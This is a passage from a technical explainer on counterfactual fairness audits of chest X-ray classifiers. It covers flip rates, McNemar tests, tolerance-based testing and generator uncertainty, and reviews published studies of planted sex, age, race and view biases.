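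The weights matter most for age. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim and colleagues allow equal weights, weights that match the test set, or weights that match an outside population. Their experiments weight eight ages from 20 to 90 equally, so a quarter of the images show patients aged 20 or 30, although few CheXpert patients are that young. The generator is least reliable at such ages, and the hospital may rarely see patients that young. Changing each patient's age by 10 or 20 years in either direction keeps the images closer to real cases.

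In a sex or race audit, the auditor normally holds age, disease and X-ray view (if the graph includes it) at their recorded values. In an age audit, the auditor normally holds disease fixed too, as explained earlier.

If the auditor samples several counterfactuals of one X-ray, they should generate each changed image and its null image from the same noise, so that only the attribute differs between them. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, took this approach with photographs of faces, comparing each altered face with a regenerated version of the original because their generator did not reproduce photographs perfectly.

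### The measures

Let g(x) be the classifier's output for image x. For patient i, xᵢ is the original X-ray, xᵢ⁰ is the null image, and xᵢ(a) is the image with the attributes set to a. There are N patients. The weight of value a is q(a), and the weights sum to 1.

signed mean change = (1/N) Σᵢ [g(xᵢ(a)) − g(xᵢ⁰)]

averaged prediction p̄ᵢ = Σₐ q(a) g(xᵢ(a))

variance across interventions = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₐ q(a) [g(xᵢ(a)) − p̄ᵢ]²

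flip rate = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₐ q(a) 1[diagnosis on xᵢ(a) ≠ diagnosis on xᵢ]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The last three measures come from Ibrahim and colleagues.

The auditor needs the disease label yᵢ to tell whether the diagnoses became more or less accurate, because none of the measures above shows this. The loss Lᵢ(a) is the training penalty from the first section, computed from yᵢ and the output g(xᵢ(a)). The average loss is the weighted mean of Lᵢ(a) over values and patients. The tail loss is the mean over only the worst share of each patient's images, such as the worst tenth, and the worst-case loss uses only the single worst image. The auditor can also use the averaged prediction p̄ᵢ in the loss formula in place of g(xᵢ(a)).

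As an invented example, take a 70-year-old man with an effusion. The classifier returns 0.68 on his original X-ray and these values on four generated images:

| | Aged 50 | Aged 70 |
|---|---|---|
| As a man | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| As a woman | 0.42 | 0.54 |

With equal weights and a threshold of 0.5, the measures for this patient are:

| Measure | Value | Needs a disease label |
|---|---|---|
| Signed change, man to woman at 70 | −0.12 | no |
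| Averaged prediction | 0.55 | no |
| Variance across interventions | 0.0075 | no |
| Flip rate | 25% | no |
| Loss of the averaged prediction | 0.60 | yes |
| Average loss | 0.61 | yes |
| Tail loss, worst half | 0.74 | yes |
| Worst-case loss | 0.87 | yes |

The four losses always come in this order. The loss of the averaged prediction is the lowest because averaging partly cancels errors in opposite directions. The auditor can also use the order to check the arithmetic. In one row of Ibrahim and colleagues' results, the worst-case loss (1.390) is lower than the loss over the worst tenth of images (1.991), so at least one figure must be wrong.

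The worst-case loss needs care because it grows with the number of images per patient. If a patient's outputs varied only through normally distributed random error, the highest of 4 would lie about 1.0 standard deviation above the average and the highest of 16 about 1.8. A classifier that ignores age and sex would appear less safe in an audit with more images. Tail losses over a larger share of the images are less sensitive to the number of images.

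The flip rate depends on which images the auditor counts. If the weights are equal for male and female, half of each patient's images keep the recorded sex. Suppose 12 percent of diagnoses flip when the sex changes and 4 percent when it does not. The overall flip rate is then 8 percent, which understates the effect of changing sex. An audit of sex should report the rate for changed images separately. It should also separate the results for men and women, because a shift towards disease in one group and away from it in the other would cancel in the signed mean.

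Ibrahim and colleagues define two further measures that don't require disease labels. One is the share of patients whose diagnosis differs between the original output and the averaged prediction. The other is the rank correlation between the original outputs and the averaged predictions across patients, which matters if the hospital uses the scores to decide whose X-ray a radiologist reads first. They also compute the calibration error of the averaged predictions, which does require labels.

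Even the measures marked "no" may depend on labels indirectly. A generator that takes effusion as an input needs each patient's effusion status to infer the noise. Ibrahim and colleagues' generator can predict a missing status from the image, but mistakes in that prediction then affect the counterfactuals.

### A worked example with 1,000 men

The following counts are invented. An auditor regenerates the X-rays of 1,000 men twice, once as women and once as men (the null intervention). Each row compares the diagnosis on the generated image with the diagnosis on the original.

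| | Positive to negative | Negative to positive | All flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerated as women | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Regenerated as men | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The flip rate is 12 percent. The net shift, the change in the share of positive diagnoses, is (30 − 90)/1,000, or −6 percentage points.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the imbalance between the two kinds of flip. If changing sex had no overall direction, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. With b flips one way and c the other, the test statistic is

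(b − c)²/(b + c) = (90 − 30)²/(90 + 30) = 30

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5 percent level, and a value of 30 has a probability of about 4 in 100 million. The standard error of the net shift is

√[(b + c) − (b − c)²/N]/N = √116.4/1,000 ≈ 1.1 percentage points

which gives a 95 percent interval from −8.1 to −3.9 points.

In the control, regenerating an X-ray without changing the sex already flips 4 percent of diagnoses, probably mostly for patients near the threshold, so the auditor can't attribute the full 12 percent to sex. Subtracting 4 from 12 is only a rough correction because some patients may flip in both tests. Comparing each man's female image directly with his null image would show between 80 differing diagnoses (if all 40 control flips were among the 120) and 160 (if none were).

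The net shift is the same in this comparison. The control flips are split evenly between the two directions, so the null images have as many positive diagnoses as the originals, and the female images have 60 fewer than either. McNemar's statistic for the direct comparison is therefore between 60²/160 = 22.5 and 60²/80 = 45, which is highly significant even at the lower bound.

The control would matter more if its flips went mostly in one direction. If the null intervention had flipped 35 diagnoses from positive to negative and 5 from negative to positive, regeneration alone would have produced a net shift of −3 points, and only half of the −6-point shift would be due to the change of sex.

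McNemar's test can miss reliance because it detects only a net direction. With 60 flips each way, the statistic would be zero even though 12 percent of diagnoses had changed. Dash and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier that labels photographs of celebrities as attractive or not. Brightening the photographs flipped 19 percent of labels but produced almost no net shift. Giving people brown hair and pale skin also flipped 19 percent, but the net shift towards "attractive" was 16 points. An auditor should therefore report both measures and test whether the counterfactuals flip more diagnoses than the control does. In the example, 120 flips is significantly more than the control's 40, however much the two sets of patients overlap.

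The null intervention can't reveal errors that occur only when the generator changes the attribute, such as fluid becoming fainter when the sex is changed. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) omits matched-pair comparisons of predictions, arguing that with generated images they reveal little about what a classifier has learned. This objection is sound unless independent checks show that the disease stayed the same.

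### When a shift is large enough to matter

With enough patients, even a trivial shift becomes statistically significant. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) propose testing whether a disparity exceeds a preset limit rather than whether it differs from zero. They developed the method for performance gaps between groups, but the same reasoning applies to a counterfactual shift.

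Suppose the hospital tolerates a fall of up to 5 percentage points in positive diagnoses. The estimated fall is 6 points, but the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence only that it is at least 6 − 1.645 × 1.08 = 4.2 points. Because 4.2 is below 5, the audit does not establish a violation, though it would if the limit were 3 points.

Tang and colleagues recommend a strict test for certifying a violation, where a false accusation is the more serious error, and a more sensitive test for screening, where missing a problem is more serious. A developer deciding which groups to study further can use the sensitive test despite its additional false alarms, but a regulator who might withdraw a product needs the strict one.

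### Are counterfactual estimates more precise for rare groups?

Ibrahim and colleagues argue mathematically that counterfactual images can make estimates for small groups more precise. To estimate the average score of Black patients, for example, an auditor would normally use only the real images of Black patients. With a generator, the auditor can show every test patient as Black and average the scores over the whole test set.

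Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients are Black and the variance of their scores is 0.04. The variance of the ordinary average is

0.04/500 = 0.00008

If the generator is perfect, the average over all 10,000 patients has a variance of 0.04/10,000 = 0.000004, which is 20 times smaller. Random noise from the generator hardly matters, since noise with the same variance as the scores would at most double this figure.

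A systematic error does matter because averaging does not reduce it. If the generated images score 0.02 too high on average, the expected squared error is

0.000004 + 0.02² = 0.000404

This is five times the error of the ordinary average. The 10,000 generated images are then as informative as about 99 real patients, fewer than the 500 the auditor already has.

The generator improves on the real data only if its bias is below √(0.00008 − 0.000004), or about 0.009. The auditor can't confirm this with the same 500 patients, because their average has a standard error of 0.009. In a group of 50 patients, the generator could have a bias of up to 0.028 and still give the better estimate. But it has also had fewer examples of such a small group to learn from, so its bias is probably larger.

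A second condition concerns the patients themselves. The counterfactual average equals the group's real average only if everything the generator holds fixed has the same distribution in the group as in the whole test set. Take the effusion rates from the MIMIC-CXR sample described earlier, 16 percent for Black patients and 27 percent for White patients. Imagine a classifier that ignores race and gives an average score of 0.7 with an effusion and 0.1 without. Its real average for Black patients is

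0.16 × 0.7 + 0.84 × 0.1 = 0.196

Now suppose the other 9,500 patients are White, and a perfect generator shows all 10,000 as Black without changing their disease. The overall prevalence is 26.5 percent, so the average becomes 0.259. The difference of 0.063 is real, but it comes from prevalence, not from the classifier or the generator.

Ibrahim and colleagues equalised prevalence between the sexes and across three age groups in their main test sets. For effusion, this removes this problem when the attribute is sex or age, but not necessarily when it is race. An auditor can also weight the patients so that their ages and diseases match those of the group, but cannot match differences that the dataset doesn't record.

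The counterfactual average instead estimates what the classifier would report if these same patients were all Black, which is usually what an audit for reliance needs. Comparing the same patients is also more precise. In the worked example, the standard error of the net shift was 1.1 points. Comparing 1,000 men with 1,000 different women, with positive rates of 30 and 24 percent, would give a standard error of 2.0 points. The added precision is useful only if the generator's bias is small compared with the shift.

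Evidence that generated test images help with small groups is limited. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) reports that synthetic test data gave better estimates of performance in small groups than real test data alone. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on chest CT scans of patients with and without COVID-19. They generated scans of new patients from text prompts, then compared both this synthetic test set and a small real one with a large real reference set. The synthetic set was closer to the reference in the rarest combinations of age and sex, and the small real set was closer in the common ones.

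This fits the calculation above, but two features of the CT study weaken the evidence. The researchers drew the reference set from a pool in which about 72 percent of the images had been used to train the generator. Also, a separate classifier recognised the intended age group in only 37 percent of the synthetic images, compared with 20 percent for guessing among the five groups. Many of the synthetic scans therefore may not have represented the intended age group.

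Analysing generated images as if they were real also makes confidence intervals too narrow, a problem that *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes for synthetic data in general. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) mentions one correction, which is to keep the synthetic sample small enough that random error still outweighs the bias. In the example, that would be fewer than 100 images.

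In *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025) generate each synthetic example from a real one and measure how well the synthetic data predict the real data. In large samples, their estimate is at least as precise as one from the real data alone, even if the synthetic data are useless. They tested the method on text. Counterfactual X-rays are also generated from individual patients' images, but an auditor can measure the generator's error against real images only when the attribute stays the same, so the real images can't fully correct for errors when it changes.

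### Intersections and multiple tests

An auditor can study an intersection such as race and sex by changing one attribute and reporting the results for each combined group, or by changing both attributes at once. Reporting by group shows, for example, whether changing sex affects the output more for Black patients than for White patients. Changing both attributes can reveal flips that separate changes miss. If changing sex and changing race each lower the logit by 0.3, and the effects add, an output of 0.62 becomes 0.55 after either change but 0.47 after both. At a threshold of 0.5, only the joint change flips the diagnosis.

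Changing several attributes together does not necessarily make the images much worse. Xing and colleagues changed two, three or four attributes, chosen at random from view, sex, age and effusion. The success rate for sex and effusion varied by less than 2 percentage points, and the round-trip distance rose from 0.055 to 0.069. They did not change race, so an auditor who changes race and sex together has to repeat the image checks for that combination.

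When a group is small, the auditor needs a version of McNemar's test that works with few flips. Suppose an auditor regenerates 50 Black women as Black men, and 9 diagnoses flip one way and 2 the other. The exact test gives a p value of 0.065, and the formula used above gives 0.035. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, gives 0.039. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared these tests in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact test was too conservative, with a false positive rate that barely exceeded 3 percent instead of the intended 5. The rate never exceeded 5 percent for the mid-p test or 5.4 percent for the simple formula. Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact test and against the continuity correction that many textbooks add to the formula.

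All versions of the test assume one independent pair per patient. If some patients have several X-rays or generated images, the auditor should bootstrap by patient instead, as for performance gaps.

An audit of many groups also needs a correction for multiple testing. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. The auditor sorts the m p values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank × 0.05/m, and flags that group and all those before it. With p values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.020, 0.030, 0.20 and 0.60, the fourth is the last within its limit, which is 4 × 0.05/6 = 0.033, so the auditor flags four groups. If the auditor instead compared every p value with 0.05/m, which limits the chance of even one false alarm, they would flag two.

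Tang and colleagues prove that their strict test works with this procedure when the groups do not overlap, but some groups, such as women and Black women, overlap. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) instead uses the bootstrap to compute limits that hold for all groups in a chosen collection at once.

### Repeating the audit with other generators and graphs

The interval from −8.1 to −3.9 points in the worked example reflects only the uncertainty from which patients were sampled. Retraining the generator from a different random start, or using a generator of a different design, might give a different result. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) therefore recommends using an ensemble of generators, and found that this helped most clearly with small groups.

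Suppose three generators give net shifts of −4, −6 and −8 points on the same patients. The standard deviation of these shifts is 2 points, almost twice the 1.1-point standard error from sampling patients. Combining the two gives a standard error of √(1.1² + 2²) ≈ 2.3 points for any one generator's result, and the interval around −6 widens to between −10.5 and −1.5. Three generators give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the auditor should report each generator's result as well as the combined interval.

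The same applies to the causal graph. When an audit changes sex or race and holds everything else fixed, the main choice is which variables feed into the image. For example, the auditor can change sex once with lung size in the graph and held fixed, and once with lung size left out. If diagnoses flip only in the second version, the classifier may be responding to lung size. The auditor can make a similar comparison by adding the X-ray view or body size to the graph. If plausible graphs give shifts of opposite sign, the audit has not established the direction of the shift.

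Real images provide another check on the generator. Stammel and colleagues compared generated test sets with real ones from the target group, matched to the original patients by age band and pneumonia status. An auditor can compare the classifier's scores on images of men regenerated as women with its scores on images of real women of similar age and disease. A large difference suggests a fault in the generator, although unrecorded differences between the men and the women could also cause it.

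### What to disclose

Readers of an audit need enough detail to repeat the calculations and to see which choices affected them. The report should give:

- the version of the classifier, its threshold and how it prepares images
- the number of patients in each group, and how many the auditor excluded and why
- the attribute values, their weights and the variables held fixed
- the causal graph, the generator's training data and the results of the image checks for each group
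- the counts of flips in both directions, for the changed images and for the null intervention
- the tolerance, the number of groups tested and the correction for multiple tests
- the results from every generator and graph, including those that disagree
- the formula for each measure

The formulas are necessary because the names of the measures are not standard. Ibrahim and colleagues define one measure as the share of patients whose diagnosis changes when the averaged prediction replaces the original output. In the caption to their results, they describe it as the average absolute difference between the two scores. If the original output is 0.51 and the averaged prediction is 0.49 for every patient, the first definition gives 100 percent at a threshold of 0.5 and the second gives 0.02.

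## What published audits have found

In most published counterfactual audits, researchers test the method by building a known bias into a classifier and checking whether the audit finds it. Few studies have examined chest X-ray classifiers without a planted bias. One of the earliest causal audits concerned photographs of faces.

### An early audit of a face classifier

Dash and colleagues audited the attractiveness classifier mentioned in the previous section. Two earlier groups had altered faces to look for bias, but their methods ignored causal links between attributes, such as the effect of age on grey hair. Dash and colleagues added a causal graph, altered 10,000 test photographs and measured bias as the net shift towards "attractive". Changing only the hair colour produced a net shift between −2 and 4 percentage points. When they also made the skin pale, the shift was 7 points with blond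 hair and 16 points with black or brown hair, so most of the bias concerned skin colour.

They then retrained the classifier with a penalty on any difference between its outputs for a photograph and its counterfactual. This cut the shift for black hair and pale skin from 15.9 points to 3.2, while accuracy fell only from 82.6 to 82.3 percent. However, the same generator supplied the images for both the retraining and the second audit, which may have made the classifier look fairer than it was.

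Dash and colleagues chose not to change sex in their counterfactual images. They argued that social perceptions of gender are too inconsistent for anyone to draw an unbiased causal graph. They also called their method an early prototype, unsuitable for deployment. Later X-ray audits do change sex, but Xing and colleagues treat this as a question about how the image would look and acknowledge its ethical limitations.

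### Planted sex and age bias

Ibrahim and colleagues tested their measures on effusion classifiers with known biases. They built three series of classifiers. Each series started from the same ordinary classifier and increased the bias in three steps:

- adding 0.5, 1 or 2 to the logit for female patients
- removing 80, 90 or 95 percent of men with an effusion and women without one from the training data
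- removing up to 80, 90 or 95 percent of training images, most often those of young patients with an effusion and old patients without one

The table gives the number of steps, out of nine, at which each loss rose, averaged over three repetitions. A good measure of bias should rise at all nine steps, while one unrelated to bias would rise at four or five by chance.

| | Trained and tested on CheXpert | Trained and tested on MIMIC-CXR | Trained on CheXpert, tested on MIMIC-CXR |
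|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss on real images | 6.3 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Loss of the averaged prediction | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Average loss | 8.7 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| Tail loss, worst half | 8.3 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| Tail loss, worst tenth | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Worst-case loss | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

The counterfactual losses followed the planted bias better than the ordinary loss did, although the advantage was small for the most extreme measures. The result was clearer for calibration on CheXpert, where the calibration error of the averaged predictions rose at all nine steps and the ordinary calibration error rose at only four. On MIMIC-CXR, they rose at nine and eight steps, respectively.

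The first series is an easy test because its bias depends on the patient's recorded sex. An audit can reveal that bias by changing the record, even if the generator draws male and female anatomy badly. The other two series test whether the generator can reveal a bias that the classifier learned from images.

In the second series, the measures separate biased classifiers from the ordinary one but barely distinguish between degrees of bias. On CheXpert, the average loss rose from 0.594 for the ordinary classifier to 0.687 for the mildest sex bias, and was 0.699 for both stronger versions. Part of the first increase may be due to the much smaller training set left after removing 80 percent of two large groups, since a classifier trained on fewer images may perform worse on generated ones. A classifier trained on an unbiased set of the same reduced size would be a better baseline.

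### What one flip rate can tell an auditor

The experiments compare ten classifiers, but a hospital usually has one. The flip rates below come from the classifiers that Ibrahim and colleagues trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR.

| Classifier | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.3% |
| Strongest sex bias in the training data | 15.8% |
| Strongest age bias in the training data | 17.4% |
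| 1 added to women's logits | 18.8% |
| 2 added to women's logits | 24.3% |

With the strongest sex bias, about 4 percent of the men and 94 percent of the women in the training set had an effusion after the removals, assuming that 44 percent of each sex had one before, the overall rate in CheXpert. Yet this bias raised the flip rate by only 1.5 percentage points. The rise is small partly because the rate is averaged over each patient's 16 images, half of which keep the recorded sex. If the bias affected only the other half, the flip rate among those images would rise by 3 points, which is still small. The classifier may depend less on sex at the second hospital, or the generator, which Ibrahim and colleagues trained on CheXpert, may change sex too weakly in images from MIMIC-CXR.

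An auditor who measured a flip rate of 15.8 percent on a single classifier could not tell whether it was the heavily biased one. The test set has 28,189 studies, so sampling error is only a few tenths of a point. But Ibrahim and colleagues' results don't include a null intervention, so the flip rate without any reliance on age or sex is unknown. If a null intervention alone flipped 14 percent of diagnoses, the ordinary classifier might hardly rely on age or sex. If it flipped 2 percent, the ordinary classifier would already rely on them heavily, and the planted bias would have added little.

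Flip rates from one hospital can't serve as the baseline for another. Adding 1 to women's logits gave a flip rate of 28.9 percent for the classifier trained and tested on CheXpert, but 15.3 percent for the one trained and tested on MIMIC-CXR. The planted bias was the same in both, so the difference must come from the patients, the underlying classifiers or the generated images.

An auditor can calibrate the flip rate for a particular hospital by adding known constants to the classifier's scores for women and measuring how much the flip rate rises. This requires only the scores and each patient's recorded sex, so it also works for a product whose network is secret. It would show how large an offset must be for the audit to detect it in that hospital's patients, but not how well the generator reveals a bias that the classifier learned from anatomy.

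Ibrahim and colleagues also propose using their label-free measures instead of performance gaps when disease labels are unavailable. Across 21 trained classifiers, they found that these measures correlated strongly with the largest AUC gap between groups. They excluded the classifiers that add a constant to women's logits. The constant raises the flip rate without raising the AUC gap, so the two measures are not interchangeable, and including those classifiers would have weakened the correlation for sex.

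### A statistical test for dependence on race

*AI alignment in medical imaging* tests whether a classifier's diagnosis depends on race. It covers five findings in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and has four steps.

1. An encoder compresses each X-ray into a code.
2. A second network shifts the code to remove information about race.
3. A diffusion model uses the shifted code to draw the patient as Asian, Black and White.
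4. The classifier reads the three images, and a paired t-test checks whether its results depend on race.

The second step worked well by the study's own measure. On CheXpert, a small network predicted race with an AUC of 0.89 from the original codes but only 0.52 from the shifted codes. A separate classifier recognised the intended race in 89 to 94 percent of the generated images.

Removing information about race from the code may also remove information about disease. In Glocker and colleagues' CheXpert sample, effusions were more common in White patients' images than in Black patients', so a code that records an effusion also carries a little information about race. A network that has to remove all information about race may therefore discard some of the information about the fluid. The diffusion model receives only the code and the race, so it could then restore an amount of fluid typical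 of that race. The test would attribute the resulting change in diagnosis to the classifier.

**An error in the theorem.** The paper's Theorem 1 is meant to justify the fourth step. For an image x, let f(x) be the diagnosis, 1 for disease and 0 for no disease, and let p(x) be the classifier's probability of disease. The theorem states that a classifier ignores race if and only if

E[f(x_own) p(x_own)] = E[f(x_Asian) p(x_Asian) + f(x_Black) p(x_Black) + f(x_White) p(x_White)]

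where x_own is the generated image with the patient's recorded race. This cannot be right as printed. If a classifier ignores race and reports disease with a probability of 0.8 on all three images, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 2.4. The two sides are equal only if the classifier practically never reports disease.

The mistake is in the last line of the proof, in the appendix to the preprint of *AI alignment in medical imaging*. The proof correctly begins by comparing the average of the squared outputs with the square of the average output. These are equal only when the output is the same for every race. The last line replaces the square of the average with a plain sum over the races, which omits both the weight of each race and the products between different races.

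The next table shows two invented patients, with the three races weighted equally. One classifier returns 0.7 for every race. The other returns 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5.

| | Ignores race | Depends on race |
|---|---|---|
| Left side: average of the squares | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Right side as printed: sum of the squares | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| Right side with weights added | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Right side with weights and products between races | 0.49 | 0.49 |

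Adding the weights alone doesn't repair the theorem, because both sides are then equal for every classifier, so the test could never detect anything. With the products included, the sides are equal for the first classifier and differ by 0.02 for the second, which is the variance across interventions from the previous section.

The printed formula would reject almost every classifier, but the study reports rejection rates close to zero for some groups of classifiers, so the researchers' program presumably computes something else. Anyone who wants to use the test should start from the published code and check what it calculates.

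The researchers first tested 1,000 simple classifiers on six tasks, using artificial data for which they could calculate the true counterfactuals. The test flagged 96.1 percent of the biased classifiers as biased, but it also falsely flagged 22.0 percent of those the researchers counted as nearly fair.

For the X-rays, the researchers trained ten networks on each dataset and saved ten versions of each network, for a total of 100 classifiers per dataset. Versions from one training run resemble each other, so the results are closer to evidence from ten classifiers than from 100. The researchers planted no bias in these classifiers. Averaged over the five findings, the test rejected 96.3 percent of the classifiers they counted as biased on CheXpert and 95.7 percent on MIMIC-CXR. It also rejected 15.3 and 14.7 percent of the least biased ones, respectively, about three times the 5 percent expected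 at the test's significance level.

Some of these false alarms may be correct detections. The researchers count a classifier as nearly fair if setting the race leaves the expected diagnosis unchanged in at least 80 percent of cases. Such a classifier may still respond to race in up to a fifth of cases, and a sensitive test should reject it.

A more serious problem is that, for real X-rays, this share comes from the same generator as the test. Suppose the generator makes an effusion fainter whenever it draws a patient as Black. A classifier that responds only to fluid would then appear biased in both the test and the reference standard, and the study would count the rejection as a success. The figures of 96.3 and 95.7 percent therefore measure how well two calculations on the same images agree. The researchers acknowledge that their reference is a proxy and cannot fully capture causal effects.

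Comparisons of group averages agreed less well with this reference, but there was no reason to expect close agreement, because they measure performance gaps or differences in the rate of positive diagnoses. Dash and colleagues' method, which the researchers adapted by adding a t-test, is a fairer comparison. On the artificial data, the adapted method rejected at least 25 percent of the nearly fair classifiers in several tasks where the new test rejected fewer.

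Nobody planted a bias in these classifiers, so the study is also an audit of ordinary research classifiers. For effusion, every classifier in both datasets fell below the 80 percent limit, and the test rejected most of them. For the other findings, some classifiers were above the limit and others below it.

Averaged over the ten networks, the CheXpert AUC for effusion was 0.88 for Black patients, 0.86 for White patients and 0.85 for Asian patients. For an enlarged heart, it was 0.84 for Black patients and 0.91 for White patients, and all ten networks performed better for White patients. Effusion therefore had the smaller performance gap, despite the clearest apparent reliance on race. This is consistent with performance gaps and reliance on race being different things, but also with the generator altering fluid more than it alters the heart. The study's test for artefacts included only healthy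 patients, so it can't exclude the second explanation.

### A planted link between view and effusion

Xing and colleagues avoided the circular reference standard by introducing a shortcut of known strength. They selected NIH images so that effusion became increasingly common in posteroanterior views, the reverse of the usual clinical pattern. They trained a DenseNet-121 at each of ten levels of this association and used RadCF to change the view in the test images.

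The share of diagnoses that changed with the view rose from 11 percent at the weakest level to 47 percent at the strongest, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across the ten levels. The control without a generator stayed flat. AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84.

View and effusion were still linked at the weakest level, where 17.9 percent of posteroanterior images and 9.9 percent of anteroposterior images showed an effusion. The 11 percent may therefore already include some reliance on the view.

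In a second experiment, the researchers tried to remove the shortcut. They compared ordinary training with three ways of enlarging the training set: duplicating rare combinations of view and effusion, applying standard random alterations, and adding counterfactual images with the view changed.

| | Weakest link | Medium link | Strongest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion rate, anteroposterior | 9.9% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
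| Effusion rate, posteroanterior | 17.9% | 39.7% | 81.0% |
| Changed diagnoses, ordinary training | 7.0% | 25.3% | 59.3% |
| Changed diagnoses, rare cases duplicated | 21.4% | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| Changed diagnoses, random alterations | 8.8% | 26.3% | 65.5% |
| Changed diagnoses, counterfactuals added | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.5% |
| AUC on real images, ordinary training | 0.841 | 0.816 | 0.703 |
| AUC on real images, counterfactuals added | 0.852 | 0.819 | 0.712 |
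| AUC gap between views, ordinary training | 0.081 | 0.062 | 0.084 |

Only the counterfactual images kept the rate near its starting level, and they did not lower AUC. The training and audit images came from different versions of RadCF, but both versions started from the same model pretrained on CheXpert, so they may share some faults.

The last row shows that, with ordinary training, the share of changed diagnoses rose more than eightfold while the AUC gap between the two views hardly changed. An audit that relied on performance gaps could therefore have missed the problem. Overall AUC fell from 0.841 to 0.703, so a developer who knew what a good classifier achieves would have suspected a problem, but could not have told from the fall that the view was responsible.

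The rates also vary between training runs. At the strongest level, ordinary training gave a rate of 47 percent in the first experiment and 59 percent in the second, where the standard deviation over five runs was 20 points. The trend across levels is convincing, but the rate for any single classifier is much less certain.

View is not a protected attribute, and it is easier to audit than most attributes. RadCF changed it successfully in more than 99 percent of images, compared with 96 percent for sex. The experiment shows that an audit can detect strong reliance on a feature that the generator changes almost perfectly, but not how well the same audit would detect weaker reliance on sex or race.

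### Comparing the results with real images

One reference standard outside the generator is a planted bias, and another is real images from a different group of patients or a different scanner. Stammel and colleagues used generated images to predict how a classifier's performance would change with the scanner or the patients' recorded sex, then measured the change on real images.

In one set of experiments, the predicted and real changes had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best conventional stress test. The method predicted the right direction for every combination of model and change in some experiments and for 83 percent in another. The rank correlation was only 0.49, so the method was better at separating large changes from small ones than at ranking similar changes.

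This is useful evidence that generated images can represent a group as a whole, but weaker evidence about flip rates, which depend on each patient's own counterfactual.

### Adding disease to test released models

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) audited models that anyone can download, but for a different kind of shortcut. They examined whether adding one disease to a normal X-ray raises a model's output for other diseases. They tested two classifiers from the public TorchXRayVision library and two foundation models, ElixrB and Ark+. Their generator follows a text prompt, such as "right upper lobe mass", and has no causal graph.

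A radiologist and a radiology resident each read 400 edited images. They judged 93 percent realistic and found the requested disease in 89 to 99 percent of cases for the six diseases that Cooke and colleagues later used. The readers saw no real images for comparison, which may have made their ratings too favourable.

All four models responded to diseases that were not in the prompt. In Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the output for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. The effects were larger in ElixrB, where the outputs for pneumonia and edema (fluid in the lung tissue) rose by 58 to 75 points.

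Some of these responses may have been correct. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 92 percent of the images with added edema, and in 35 to 50 percent of the images for most other added diseases. A model that predicts an enlarged heart in one of those images would be correct. Both foundation models also tended to predict edema whichever disease the researchers added. This could be a shortcut or a response to traces of the editing. Regenerating the normal X-rays without adding a disease would help to distinguish the two.

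Cooke and colleagues also trained a classifier on a mixture of real and edited images. It largely stopped responding to unrelated diseases, and its AUC improved for five of the six findings in external tests. But because each edited image had only one added disease, the classifier developed a tendency to underestimate a second disease when one was already present.

### The designs compared

| Study | What changes | Source of the bias | Reference standard | Main result |
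|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Hair and skin colour in photographs | Ordinary training | None | Net shift of up to 16 points with pale skin |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sex and age | Planted, with an ordinary classifier as baseline | Order of the planted biases | Counterfactual losses rise in 7.0 to 8.7 of 9 steps, ordinary loss in 6.3 to 7.0 |
| *AI alignment in medical imaging* | Race | Ordinary training | Dependence on race, computed with the same generator | About 96% detection and 15% false alarms |
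| Xing and colleagues | X-ray view | Planted | Strength of the planted link | Changed diagnoses rise from 11% to 47% |
| Stammel and colleagues | Scanner and recorded sex | Differences between real groups | Performance on real images | Correlation of 0.93 in one set of experiments |
| Cooke and colleagues | Added disease | Already in four released models | Radiologists' readings of the edited images | Outputs also rise for diseases not requested |

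Audits of classifiers with a planted bias have the strongest reference standards. They show what an audit can detect, but provide the least evidence of how much ordinary classifiers rely on protected attributes.

### Audits of ordinary and deployed models

As of December 2026, no published counterfactual audit by sex, age or race appears to cover a chest X-ray product that hospitals use. Cooke and colleagues' four models come closest to finished products, but the counterfactual images in that study changed only disease. Lotfinia and colleagues compared 117 chest X-ray models by race and sex without counterfactuals, and found significant sex differences in false positive rate in at least 101 of them.

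Two of the studies above include classifiers trained without a planted bias, but neither establishes how strongly those classifiers rely on a protected attribute. Ibrahim and colleagues' results lack a null intervention, and *AI alignment in medical imaging* has no reference standard for X-rays that is independent of its generator.

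## Deciding whether a changed prediction is unfair

A diagnosis that changes with a patient's age or sex is not necessarily unfair. Effusions are more common in old age, and breast tissue can make them harder to see. To judge a change, the auditor has to decide which influences of a protected attribute are acceptable. The hospital should settle this before anyone sees the results, because a medical justification is easy to find afterwards.

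### Counterfactual fairness

The standard definition comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols,

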